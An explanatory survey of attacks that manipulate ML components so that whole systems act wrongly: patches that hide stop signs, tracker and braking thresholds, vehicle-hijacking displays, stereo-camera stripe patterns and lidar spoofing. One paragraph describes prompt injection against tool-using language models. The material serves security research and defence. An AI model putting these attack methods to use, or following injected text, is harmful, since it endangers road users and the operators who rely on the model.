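# System manipulation attacks on machine learning components inside automated systems

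## How a model's output becomes an action, and where an attacker can intervene

In a system manipulation attack, the attacker influences the input to a machine learning model so that the larger system acting on the model's output does what the attacker wants. The model might be the vision network in a car, the ranking model behind a social feed, the face matcher at a benefits office or a language model that handles mail. The attacker usually wants the action that follows from the output, such as braking the car, promoting a post, paying a benefit or sending a message.

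Research on fooling machine learning (ML) models is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the earliest known work to 1988 and the first demonstrations against learned spam filters to 2004. Attacks on training data followed in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. A spam filter is a simple example of a system that acts on a model's output, since that output can hide a message from the user. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) defines an ML component as a software component that implements a trained model, and an ML-based system as an information system that runs such components and uses their output.

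### From a camera to the brakes, from a click to a feed

When a self-driving car approaches a stopped van, its camera delivers a frame, which is an array of brightness values. A detector, usually a neural network, turns the frame into a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The tracker matches the new box to a van already in its memory and works out the van's distance and closing speed from how the box has moved and grown across frames. Many trackers accept an object only after its box has appeared in several frames, and keep it for a while after the boxes stop appearing. The planner combines the tracked objects with the car's position, which comes from a separate localization module, and picks a path and speed that stop the car a few metres short of the van. The controller converts the plan into brake pressure. Braking changes the car's distance from the van, so it also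 affects what the camera captures next.

Some vehicles don't have these stages and instead use a single end-to-end model that maps the image directly to a steering angle, which leaves fewer places for an error to be stopped. A model's error propagates when it passes through later stages and changes an action. In vehicles with separate stages, a detector error has to get through all of them to do this, and many errors don't.

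A recommender has no brakes, but it has the same circle. In the published description of its For You feed, X sets out a chain that collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a global pool, and then passes them to a transformer model that predicts, for each post, the probabilities of various kinds of engagement. A weighted combination of those probabilities gives the final score:

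score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight the platform gives it. The platform ranks the feed by this score, the user reacts to posts near the top, and those reactions become new input to the model. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that X released the code on 20 January 2026, and that the model takes the user's history as input and processes new engagement immediately. So a burst of clicks can change the next ranking even if nobody retrains the model.

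Both arrangements are closed loops, meaning that the system's actions change what it measures next. A closed loop is a feedback loop when a model's outputs influence its own later inputs or training data, and a recommender is the standard example. The car's movement changes its next sensor readings within a fraction of a second. A recommender's later data depends on how people respond to its recommendations, so an attacker can influence that data by acting as a user or posing as thousands of users.

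The feedback loop between users and the algorithm also makes effects hard to infer from the model alone. Twitter (now X) had earlier published a similar formula, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warns against reading that as two to four times the reach. Because score affects reach through the loop, the true gain could be smaller or larger, and only the company could know it, provided it had run the experiment. Likewise, an attacker who knows how much false clicks change a post's score doesn't yet know how much they change the feed.

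### The loop in symbols

A little notation covers both cases. Let x be the state of the world, for instance the true gap between car and van and the speed at which it is closing. Then:

- y = h(x) + a is what the sensor reports. The function h describes how the sensor turns the world into a reading, and a is the attacker's contribution, which is zero when there is no attack.
- x̂ = m(y) is the model's estimate of the state.
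- u = π(x̂) is the action, which a rule π picks from the estimate.
- x′ = f(x, u) is the next state of the world, from which the sensor takes its next reading.

For the recommender, x is what users actually like, y is the log of their clicks, a is the set of clicks an attacker adds, x̂ is the set of predicted probabilities, and u is the order of the feed.

The attacker controls a but wants a particular u, or a particular x′ later on, and can only get it through m and π. The size of the model's error is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Suppose the rule brakes whenever the estimated gap falls below 30 metres. If the attacker's choice of a makes the model estimate a true gap of 80 metres as 60, the 20-metre error doesn't trigger the brakes, but a 2-metre error that turns 31 into 29 does.

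Writing the attack as an added term a suits a sensor that returns a few numbers, such as a speedometer or a voltage meter. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022), which uses similar notation, keeps the additive term for such sensors but drops it for cameras, because the path from the world to an image and back to an estimate is too nonlinear. It treats the image as an unknown function G of the state x, and an attack replaces the true image G(x) with G(x − s), the picture the camera would have taken from a position shifted by s. For images, a is best read as shorthand for whatever change turns the true reading into the false one.

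In the lane-keeping case, the controller acts on the false position, x − s, and steers to bring it to the middle of the lane. The readings look like those of an ordinary drive while the real car moves away from the middle by s. Khazraei and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, no anomaly detector can beat a random guess by more than a small margin, and that this margin shrinks as the attacker's estimate of the true state improves. A controller that settles faster makes the conditions easier to satisfy, and a vehicle or machine that is more unstable without its controller shortens the time the attacker needs. The theorem assumes a worst case, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the dynamics. For images, Khazraei and colleagues expect that this attacker would have to tamper with the camera's firmware or its connection to the controller, which requires far more access than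 holding up a printed sign at the roadside.

### What an attacker can reach from outside

An attacker who never breaks into the software still has several ways to influence y.

An attacker can intervene first in the scene itself, by putting an object, a marking or a disguised face where a camera will record it. This is evasion, changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model produces the wrong output. The attacker must control something in view at the right moment, and the change must work at different distances and angles and in different light. How much the attacker must know about the model varies enormously. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. According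 to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a 2.5-million-dollar unemployment fraud.

An attacker can also send a false signal directly to a sensor, for example by pointing a laser at a lidar unit (which measures distance with light pulses) or by transmitting counterfeit satellite signals. This is called sensor spoofing, and it makes the sensor report something that is not there, or hide or misplace something that is. The attacker needs the right equipment, must be within range and time the signal correctly, and must know how that type of sensor turns energy into readings. The attacker may need to know very little about the model that uses those readings.

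Models also learn from data that anyone can add to, such as web pages, reviews, uploaded images and shared recordings. An attacker poisons a model by inserting data that it learns from, or later bases its outputs on, in order to change those outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks at the training stage, but the wider sense also covers a false listening history that a recommender uses each time it ranks items. The attacker must control a large enough share of the data and have some idea of which sources the developer collects, but does not need access to the finished model.

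Feedback, such as clicks, ratings, complaints and corrections, is a special case of contributed data because the system collects it continuously. Some models use online learning, which means they keep updating on data that arrives while they are in use, so each reaction can change them slightly. Attackers are limited by how many apparently independent people they can supply, so they use fake accounts, also called Sybils, which a single party runs to look like separate users. They also need to know which reactions count and roughly how much, which a published scoring formula partly reveals.

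Finally, a language model can treat text as a command as well as data. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. The attacker has to get the text into a page, message or file that the model will process, and guess what the model is doing at the time and what tools it has. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers now connect such models to web browsers and command lines, so a model that misinterprets its input can act on the mistake with no person in between.

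Researchers classify attackers by knowledge as well as by access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and observe the answers. Grey-box covers the range between. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2025) apply this scale separately to the model and to the whole vehicle. Of the 21 studies they analyse, ten describe attacks that change the vehicle's surroundings and two describe attacks that interfere with its sensors. Almost none of the attacks needs inside knowledge of the vehicle, but only four work with black-box knowledge of the model. Because the physical part of the attack looks easy but the preparation looks hard, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues doubt that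 most of these attacks would happen on real roads unless the model leaks or the attacker can build a close substitute.

Recorded cases of real evasion, at least outside vehicles, tend to involve simple methods. An attacker who wears a wig needs no access to a model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed its uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 pages that someone had altered by cropping, masking and blurring to deceive the detector. A sophisticated attack is probably the right test for a defence, but the usual attacker probably relies on crude tricks, which can be tried many times with little effort.

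### Names and boundaries

The most important distinction in judging this work is between attacks that succeed against the model and attacks that succeed against the whole system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a model-level attack as one that exploits a machine learning model's weaknesses to make the model fail, for example by misclassifying an input. They define a system-level attack as one that manipulates an autonomous vehicle's environment to make the vehicle violate its functional or safety requirements. If a classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit, a model-level attack has succeeded, but a system-level attack succeeds only if the car runs the sign.

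Their definition covers only vehicles (18 of the 21 studies concern cars and three concern drones). It is not a perfect fit even there, because six of the studies alter the model's input from inside, for example with malware, which hardly counts as manipulating the environment. The useful part of the definition is its test, which treats an attack as system-level if it is judged by whether the whole system does something wrong. This test also applies to other systems, such as a power grid or a music service.

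*SoK* (2022), a review of 53 papers on autonomous driving, calls the field "semantic AI security" and describes it by two gaps. The first is between what an attacker can do to the surroundings and what reaches the ML component (from the scene to y in the notation above). The second is between the component's error and an effect on the vehicle (from x̂ to x′). Testing a detector on digitally altered images doesn't show whether an attacker could produce those inputs by changing the surroundings, or whether the detector's errors would affect the vehicle.

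The closest phrase to "system manipulation attack" is "online system manipulation", which has a narrower meaning. It comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group on machine learning security. The institute's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, lists 78 risks, and ranks online system manipulation third in its top ten. In this attack, an attacker nudges a system that is still learning until it has slowly retrained itself to do the wrong thing. A frozen model in a car is not vulnerable to this attack, even if a sticker can fool it.

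McGraw and colleagues list the other parts of the broader term under separate headings. "Controlled input stream" covers a person being assessed by a model, such as a loan applicant, who shapes the data about themselves. "Looped input" is system output that returns to the input. "Error propagation" is the risk that a wrong classification passes into a larger decision process and changes it unnoticed, which testing the model in isolation may miss. "Overconfidence" arises when a larger system treats a model's output as high-confidence data, so that people look less closely and an attack is easier to overlook. McGraw and colleagues describe an attack as a coordinated exploit of several risks, and system manipulation in the broad sense fits this description. A false reading enters through an input the attacker controls and propagates because no later step checks it. In a recommender, it may then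 return as the next input.

They also make a distinction that is useful for online learning, where the same click can be both an input and training data. Manipulating an input changes how the system responds to that input, whereas manipulating training data changes how it responds to future inputs. The same click can therefore be evasion when the system processes it and poisoning once the model trains on it. Resetting the model to an earlier state would undo only the poisoning.

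Two neighbouring attacks fall outside the term. The first is tampering with the output channel, tenth in the Berryville list, in which an attacker gets between the model and whatever receives its output. The attacker changes x̂ or u after the model has run, so the model's own output may have been correct. Encryption and authentication on the link can stop this attack, but they can't stop a printed patch, whose image can mislead the model even over a secure connection. Researchers do not always make this distinction. One of the 21 vehicle studies uses malware that adds noise to the outputs of the detector, the tracker and the sensor fusion stage (which combines several sensors into one estimate), and on a strict reading this is output channel tampering.

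The second is model extraction, the theft of a model's parameters or behaviour, often by sending it many queries and recording the answers. Kawamoto and colleagues class this as a loss of confidentiality, separate from attacks that make a system malfunction. Extraction alone doesn't change what happens to the car, the feed or the payment. It can still be a first step towards manipulation, since a good enough copy gives a black-box attacker close to white-box knowledge.

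## When a fooled model changes what the whole system does

A car driving towards a stop sign has many chances to detect it. At 35 miles per hour and 20 camera frames a second, the car captures a frame about every 80 centimetres, so the detector runs nearly 60 times over the last 45 metres. An attack that hides the sign in one or even most of those frames may not affect the driving. That depends on where along the approach the detector misses the sign, and on how the tracker, planner and brakes respond to the frames in which it finds the sign.

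### From a missed sign to a missed stop

The tracker filters out most isolated errors. It usually relies on a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should appear next and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. If no detection arrives, the tracker keeps the object at its predicted position. Many trackers confirm an object only after H detections in a row and delete it only after R misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses typical settings from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) and Autoware.AI (H = 3, R = 5), and from a research tracker (H = 4, R = 40).

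An attacker who wants a stop sign to disappear must therefore keep the tracker from confirming it or make the tracker delete it, which takes an unbroken run of misses. If the attack hides the sign in each frame independently with probability q, the chance that a given run of R frames is all misses is q^R. With q = 0.7, that is about 12% for R = 6 and less than one in a million for R = 40. With q = 0.95, the chances are about 74% and 13%, respectively.

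Once the tracker has confirmed the sign, the planner can bring the car to a halt at the stop line, but physics sets the latest point at which braking can start. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration b needs a distance of

d = v² / 2b

to stop. With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 36 metres at 35 mph. If the tracker first confirms the sign inside the braking distance, the car can't stop in time. There is also a limit at the far end, because beyond a certain distance the detector can't recognise the sign even without an attack, and an attacker gains nothing by hiding it there. The attack succeeds or fails in the stretch between these limits, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range.

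Suppose that this stretch contains 20 frames, that the frames are independent and that the tracker confirms the sign after any three detections. The tracker misses the sign only if the detector finds it at most twice:

P(missed) = Σ C(20, k) (1 − q)^k q^(20−k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2

If the attack hides the sign from the detector in 70% of frames, the tracker misses the sign only about 3.5% of the time, but if the attack hides it in 95% of frames, the tracker misses it about 92% of the time.

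The confirmation rule also matters a great deal. If the tracker needs three detections in a row, the same two attacks succeed about 69% and more than 99% of the time. A strict rule helps keep the car from braking for phantom objects, but it also makes a real sign easier to hide. Real frames aren't independent, because a patch that works at one distance and in one light will probably work in the next frame too. Misses therefore come in streaks, which makes an average success rate even less useful for predicting what the car will do.

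### Testing stop-sign attacks on the whole car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs get through these stages. Three of the four detectors they attacked were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process an image in one pass, and the fourth was Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage design. Against each, they used the most effective printed attack they could find. They couldn't obtain source code for any of the attacks, so they rebuilt two, RP₂ and FTE, and printed images shared by the developers of a third, SIB. The rebuilt RP₂ succeeded 61.0% of the time at distances up to 30 feet, close to the published 63.5%.

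The researchers placed full-size printed signs at the roadside and filmed them with a phone along the line a car would drive, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands, using at least 400 frames for each rate. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator, with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The simulator supplied perfect detections of the sign, and the researchers randomly dropped them at the miss rate measured for each distance. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

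The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine bands. None of them caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs in each condition.

The detection rates by distance explain why. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, YOLO v3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames under the SIB attack, which was more than enough for the tracker. The FTE attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign almost completely beyond 30 metres, but in only 12% of frames between 25 and 20 metres, where a car travelling at 35 mph still had time to brake.

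The highest figure, 71.2% for RP₂ against YOLO v2, is also the most misleading, because most of the measured success came from the detector's short range. YOLO v2 detected no stop signs beyond 20 metres, attacked or not. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for an ordinary sign is about 66%, so the attack added only five points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

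### Attacking the part of the approach that matters

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's behaviour, using a method they call SysAdv. The earlier attacks had optimised their patches over all sign sizes equally, which put too much weight on close views. For a simple camera with focal length f, a sign of width L at distance D has an image size of s = Lf/D. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign appears at size s is proportional to 1/s², so the sign looks small for most of the approach. SysAdv weights the sizes accordingly. It also optimises only for distances within the system-critical range.

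The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign, before and after the redesign. The attack was RP₂ for YOLO v2 and FTE for the other two detectors.

| Distance | YOLO v2: original | Redesigned | YOLO v3: original | Redesigned | YOLO v5: original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 24% | 88% | 0% | 35% | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 65% | 100% | 13% | 94% | 0% | 47% |
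| 20–25 m | 100% | 100% | 57% | 99% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The redesigned attack raised violations from zero to around 70% on average. For YOLO v2 at 25 mph, violations rose from 0% to 100%, although the attack's overall success against the detector rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%. For YOLO v5, they reached 100% at 35 mph and 80% at 30 mph. At 25 mph, where the car can wait until it is about 10 metres away before braking, the attack failed completely at first, and a further adjustment raised violations only to 10%. Slower cars are harder to fool here because they can use close views, which are the hardest to corrupt.

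The average covers six combinations of detector and speed, since Wang and colleagues left out combinations where the car ran the sign even without an attack. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with their first set of results, which lists no violations by unattacked cars at any speed. Neither change had much effect alone. The size correction gave an average violation rate of 20%, and the restricted range gave about 28%.

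The zero violation rate for the original attacks is uncertain, because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and braking settings for YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the original attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. With Apollo's tracker settings, it caused violations in no runs under hard braking and in 20% of runs under gentle braking, which requires the car to react from further away.

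The zero result also doesn't extend to other objects. Wang and colleagues tested a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. The original shirt, designed without knowledge of the car's tracker or brakes, led to simulated collisions with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. At 35 mph, the original shirt caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector. Published attacks on detectors therefore sometimes affect the car's behavior, and a designer can't assume that the later stages will stop them.

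These results all come from a simulator with injected perception outputs. The method preserves how detection changes with distance, but dropping each detection independently loses the streaks that occur in real video. The footage was shot on a phone on sunny days, and the attacks used full knowledge of the detector. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their attack would work on a real vehicle, and call testing commercial systems such as Tesla's an important next step.

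### When the detector is nearly right

A planner can also fail when the perception system is working very well by the usual measures. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such cases in simulation. They compared the perceived scene ŷ with the true scene y using a standard quality score m(ŷ, y), and described a driving rule by a number r that is negative when the car breaks the rule, for instance by colliding. Their aim was to find the largest α for which some sequence of perceived scenes satisfies

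m(ŷ, y) > α and r < 0.

The search began by deleting one vehicle from the perceived scene for an entire run. If this caused a collision, the search found the shortest gap in detection that still caused one. It then replaced missed detections with detections with small errors in position and heading, keeping a change only if it raised the score and the car still crashed.

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, this produced a collision with one missed detection and 383 successful ones. The mean position error was 12 centimetres and the mean heading error about 3 degrees. An overtaking manoeuvre failed with two missed detections and 339 successful ones. Most of the sequences scored above the 99th percentile of scores on recorded driving data for BEVFusion, a strong detector that combines cameras and lidar. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the driving system until 100 random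 samples of typical errors in each scenario caused no collisions, so random testing had missed these failures.

These error sequences would be difficult to exploit, because an attacker at the roadside would have to produce errors of a few centimetres at exactly the right moments. Small random changes to the errors often restored safe driving, which suggests that the dangerous sequences are isolated among many harmless ones. The simplest task, following another car in its lane, was the hardest to break. In that task, the best sequence by the same score still contained 63 missed detections and had a mean position error of more than half a metre. The results are more worrying for developers who approve a perception system on its average score, because a high score doesn't rule out a crash.

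The tracker contributed to some of these failures. Sadeghi and colleagues used one that confirms an object after a single detection and deletes it only after one second without detections, so a few missed frames could not make a vehicle disappear. But the tracker also assumes that objects move at constant velocity, so if successive position errors drift in one direction, it can treat the drift as motion. The search found such patterns, with clusters of position errors that shifted step by step.

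An attack can also make a tracker fail by slowing it down. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe SlowTrack, an attack by Ma and colleagues that makes the detector report large numbers of false boxes. Detection and tracking then take longer for each frame, so the car acts on outdated information about the road. The attack had a reported 95% success rate in causing vehicle crashes. Confirmation rules help little because the tracker has to process the false boxes before it can reject them.

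### Driving models without separate stages

An end-to-end driving model has no list of confirmed objects for a tracker to maintain. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed-loop simulator, corrupting only the camera images. One attack blurred the images to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips, as electromagnetic interference can, and a third changed pixels slightly so that a detector would find objects that were not there.

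Each run received a driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every infraction. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, and a red-light violation by 0.7. Without an attack, Transfuser scored a perfect 100. Blurring every frame reduced this to 0.13. Blurring one frame in four gave 18, and one frame in eleven, which is less than twice a second, gave 36. Transfuser completed the whole route in that last case, so the score corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles. Its average distance from the lane centre hardly changed, so a test of lane-keeping alone would have missed the problem.

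A tracker with a rule for deleting objects could have kept track of them through one bad frame in eleven. Interfuser instead has a safety controller that constrains the model's actions. Under the same sparse blur, Interfuser scored 70, close to its unattacked score of 74. The unattacked score was low because the cautious controller made the car drive too slowly to finish in time. Blurring every frame still reduced Interfuser's score to 1.5.

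The results for the coloured strips are erratic. At the highest severity, Transfuser stopped almost immediately with strips on every frame, drove perfectly with strips on every fourth frame, and scored 21.6 with strips on every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends largely on whether the distortion covers something important at a critical moment. All the tests used one route of 1,130 metres, and several attacks left the score at or above its unattacked level, so individual figures are weak evidence. The collapse under continuous blur is much less likely to be due to chance.

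Sahu and colleagues also trained a small detector to recognise the three attacks by comparing overlapping camera views and consecutive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But the test used the same kinds of attack as the training data, and the attackers didn't try to evade the detector, so the result doesn't show how well it would work if they did.

### Steering a car over many cycles

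Most of these attacks are meant to cause one bad action. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes JackZebra, an attack meant to take a car to a different destination while it drives more or less normally. A vehicle with a screen on its back drives in front of the victim and shows patterns that push the victim's driving model towards turning left, turning right or going straight. A rear-facing camera measures how the victim responds. If the victim drifts from the attacker's route, the system changes the pattern to steer it back, with a correction proportional to its distance from the route and its heading error.

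In the notation of the previous section, the attacker chooses a new a in every cycle after observing the effect of the last one, and this feedback makes up for unreliable patterns. After a change of pattern, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction only about 73% of the time for one driving model, SimLingo, and 78% for the other, TCP. Yet JackZebra brought the victim to the chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes with each model. In the stop-sign attack, by contrast, a fairly high success rate against the detector did not change what the whole system did. The stop-sign attacker has one short stretch of road and can't adjust the sign, while an attacker using the vehicle in front can correct a failure moments later.

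The attack was less reliable on longer routes. On routes with one intersection, it succeeded on 12 of 13 with SimLingo and all 13 with TCP. On routes with three intersections, it succeeded on 10 of 13 with each model. Each intersection gave the victim another chance to return to its planned route. Some attempts failed because the simulation software crashed, and others because traffic lights or narrow streets kept the attacking vehicle out of position. Sun and colleagues also tested one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, and the attack failed in three of them because of heavy rain and reflected low sun.

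The hijacked car might have seemed unremarkable to a passenger. It braked hard less often than an unattacked car that intentionally drove the same routes, and it ran no red lights. At two of five stop signs, it failed to stop at the line because it had already stopped behind the attacker. A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successful hijacks of TCP from 13 of 14 routes to 9. In four of the five failed hijacks, however, the car had already covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route, so the defence would have made little difference to a passenger on those routes.

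The attacker in the main experiments knew the driving model's parameters. Patterns made for one version of TCP also worked against two others, with victims covering between 79% and 100% of the attacker's route, but Sun and colleagues tried this on only four routes. In the physical test, a small model car drove on an indoor track with instructions to go straight and no destination. It steered left or right in response to a phone screen on the car ahead. This supports the claim that the patterns can influence steering outside a simulator, but it is little evidence that they could hijack a full-size car with a navigation system. Such a car could also compare its position with its planned route, though an attacker may be able to spoof the position estimate used for that check.

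### Which components researchers have attacked

Of the 21 studies that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed, 13 attack the perception module, the first stage of the vehicle's processing, and seven attack end-to-end models. Only one attacks prediction and planning, and none attacks a learned component for localization or control. The reviewers suggest that perception is an attractive target because an error there can cause errors in every later stage. Researchers probably also chose it because they already had many attacks on image models.

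The kind of error largely determines the kind of failure. Wrong steering predictions usually take the vehicle out of its lane or off the road, sometimes into a wall. Missing a real object or detecting a false one leads to unexpected braking, acceleration or a crash. When a model misreads a traffic light or makes a wrong decision in traffic, the vehicle may ignore the signal or hit another car.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also distinguish between attacks that aim at a particular failure and those that cause an arbitrary error and wait to see what the vehicle does. An attacker who aims at a particular failure is more likely to produce it, but needs to know more about the system. Wang and colleagues' redesign, for example, required an estimate of the car's braking distance and of the range at which its detector works.

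The review can't show how often an attack on a model makes the vehicle fail, because it excluded studies that reported no system-level failure, even those that tested attacks on an autonomous vehicle. Its search ended in January 2024. Most of the experiments it included ran in simulators, although a few used real Teslas. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found little research on why some successful attacks on a model have no effect on the vehicle, and their selection removed many of the cases that could have helped explain this.

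## False readings from cameras, lidar and satellite navigation

In the previous section, the camera recorded the printed stop signs accurately, but the detector misread the images. An attacker can also make the sensor readings themselves wrong, so that even a perfect model would give the planner false information about the road.

An attacker outside the vehicle can cause a false reading by changing the scene or interfering with the signal. Stripes can confuse a pair of cameras, for instance, and a mirror can send a lidar's pulse off to the side. Interference adds light or radio waves that the sensor can't separate from the real signal. Neither method requires access to the model, because the error arises before the model runs, in a measuring process whose physics is public. Manufacturers may use different neural networks, but their stereo cameras rely on the same geometry and their lidars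 on the same speed of light. Some knowledge of the model can still help an attacker get the false reading through the later stages.

### Stereo cameras and the wrong stripe

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and works out distance from the difference between them. A nearby object shifts noticeably from one picture to the other, while a distant hill hardly moves. If the shift, or disparity, is d pixels, the distance is

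Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the two lenses. With f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 metres, a disparity of 8.4 pixels means that the object is 84/8.4 = 10 metres away.

The hard part is finding d. For a point x in the left image, the software compares the surrounding patch with patches in the right image and gives each candidate a matching cost C(x, d), which is low when the two patches look alike. It then picks the disparity with the lowest cost. A number plate has one good match, but a striped surface has many. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the ambiguity as

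C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for any whole number n, where s is the spacing of the stripes in pixels.

Suppose the object at 10 metres carries stripes that repeat every 4.2 pixels. The correct disparity is 8.4 pixels, but 4.2 and 12.6 fit almost as well. If the software matches the wrong stripe, a disparity of 4.2 puts the object at 20 metres, which is 10 metres too far, and 12.6 puts it at 6.7 metres, which is only 3.3 metres too near. Errors also grow quickly with distance. At 40 metres the disparity is just 2.1 pixels, so a one-pixel error moves the object to 27 or 76 metres. Placing the camera's two lenses further apart reduces the distance error per pixel but doesn't remove the ambiguity between identical stripes.

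When a stereo camera finds several equally good matches between its two images, an attacker who can influence which match it selects can change the estimated distance. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the way cameras sample a scene into pixels and to calibration, which aligns the two images. It reports that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over the estimated distance of a real obstacle, without any adversarial machine learning. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Deep learning models that estimate depth had a similar weakness. The tests covered two classical matching algorithms, three deep learning models, a model that fuses stereo with lidar, and a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435.

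The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. The attack lasted half a second and triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Half a second is ten frames at 20 frames a second, which is long enough to get past many of the trackers that filter out brief errors. Because the vehicle was real, checking whether a vehicle was there would have found nothing wrong.

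This is stronger evidence than most sensor attacks have, but it comes from a controlled test facility and concerns obstacles that seem too close, which cause needless braking. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away is more dangerous because it could make the car brake too late. The 20-metre figure describes a camera's output and does not by itself establish that a car would crash. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also showed in CARLA, a driving simulator, that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

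How large the pattern must be is less clear. According to the University of Florida, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. But *DepthVanish* found that repeating a pattern inside a small patch did almost nothing. The estimated depth was 7.1 metres for a patch 7 metres away. It used a more elaborate arrangement of patterns instead. The two findings are compatible if the matching software can use the patch's edges and surroundings to tell the repeats apart, so that only some patterns work in a small area. Either way, results for a wholly striped surface shouldn't be assumed to hold for a sticker.

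Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores to identify doubtful matches. If several disparities match almost equally well, the best match is weak evidence, and the software can detect this and reject the distance. For the learned models, the team changed the model so that it responds differently to repeated patterns. These defences are useful even if nobody attacks a stereo camera, since an ordinary fence can cause the same mistake. Once the software rejects a doubtful distance, the planner must still decide whether to treat that part of the road as clear or blocked.

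Attackers can also use light to create false matches. In *DoubleStar* (2021), two projectors produced glare in both lenses of a stereo camera, and the software paired the glare from one projector with the glare from the other. One arrangement created a false nearby obstacle although the projectors were 9 metres away. Another created a false distant reading that hid the real obstacle. The attack worked on two commercial cameras, from the ZED and RealSense lines.

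### Lidar echoes, false and missing

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its return. If the echo takes time t, the distance is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from a wall 30 metres away arrives after about 200 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar records a point at 15 metres. As *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains, a basic receiver can't distinguish a genuine echo from any other light that arrives while it is listening.

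*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced an earlier injection attack on a 16-beam Velodyne lidar and found that blindly injected points did not make Baidu Apollo detect an object, because its detector required a more convincing shape. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) described a general attack that treated the detector as a black box. In a simulator, a fake vehicle just ahead made the car brake hard. An attacker therefore needs no access to the particular model but does need to know what sort of point pattern such models detect as objects.

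An attacker can make a lidar miss real objects in at least two ways. Lidars discard echoes that seem to come from too close to the sensor, since these are usually reflections from its own housing. *You Can't See Me* (2022) exploited this rule by sending false echoes that appeared to come from inside the minimum distance, which caused the lidar to lose the real ones. The attacker had to synchronize with the lidar's scan, which is possible with older lidars because they fire on a constant schedule. An attacker can also flood the receiver with rapid pulses that mask the real echo, which requires no synchronization.

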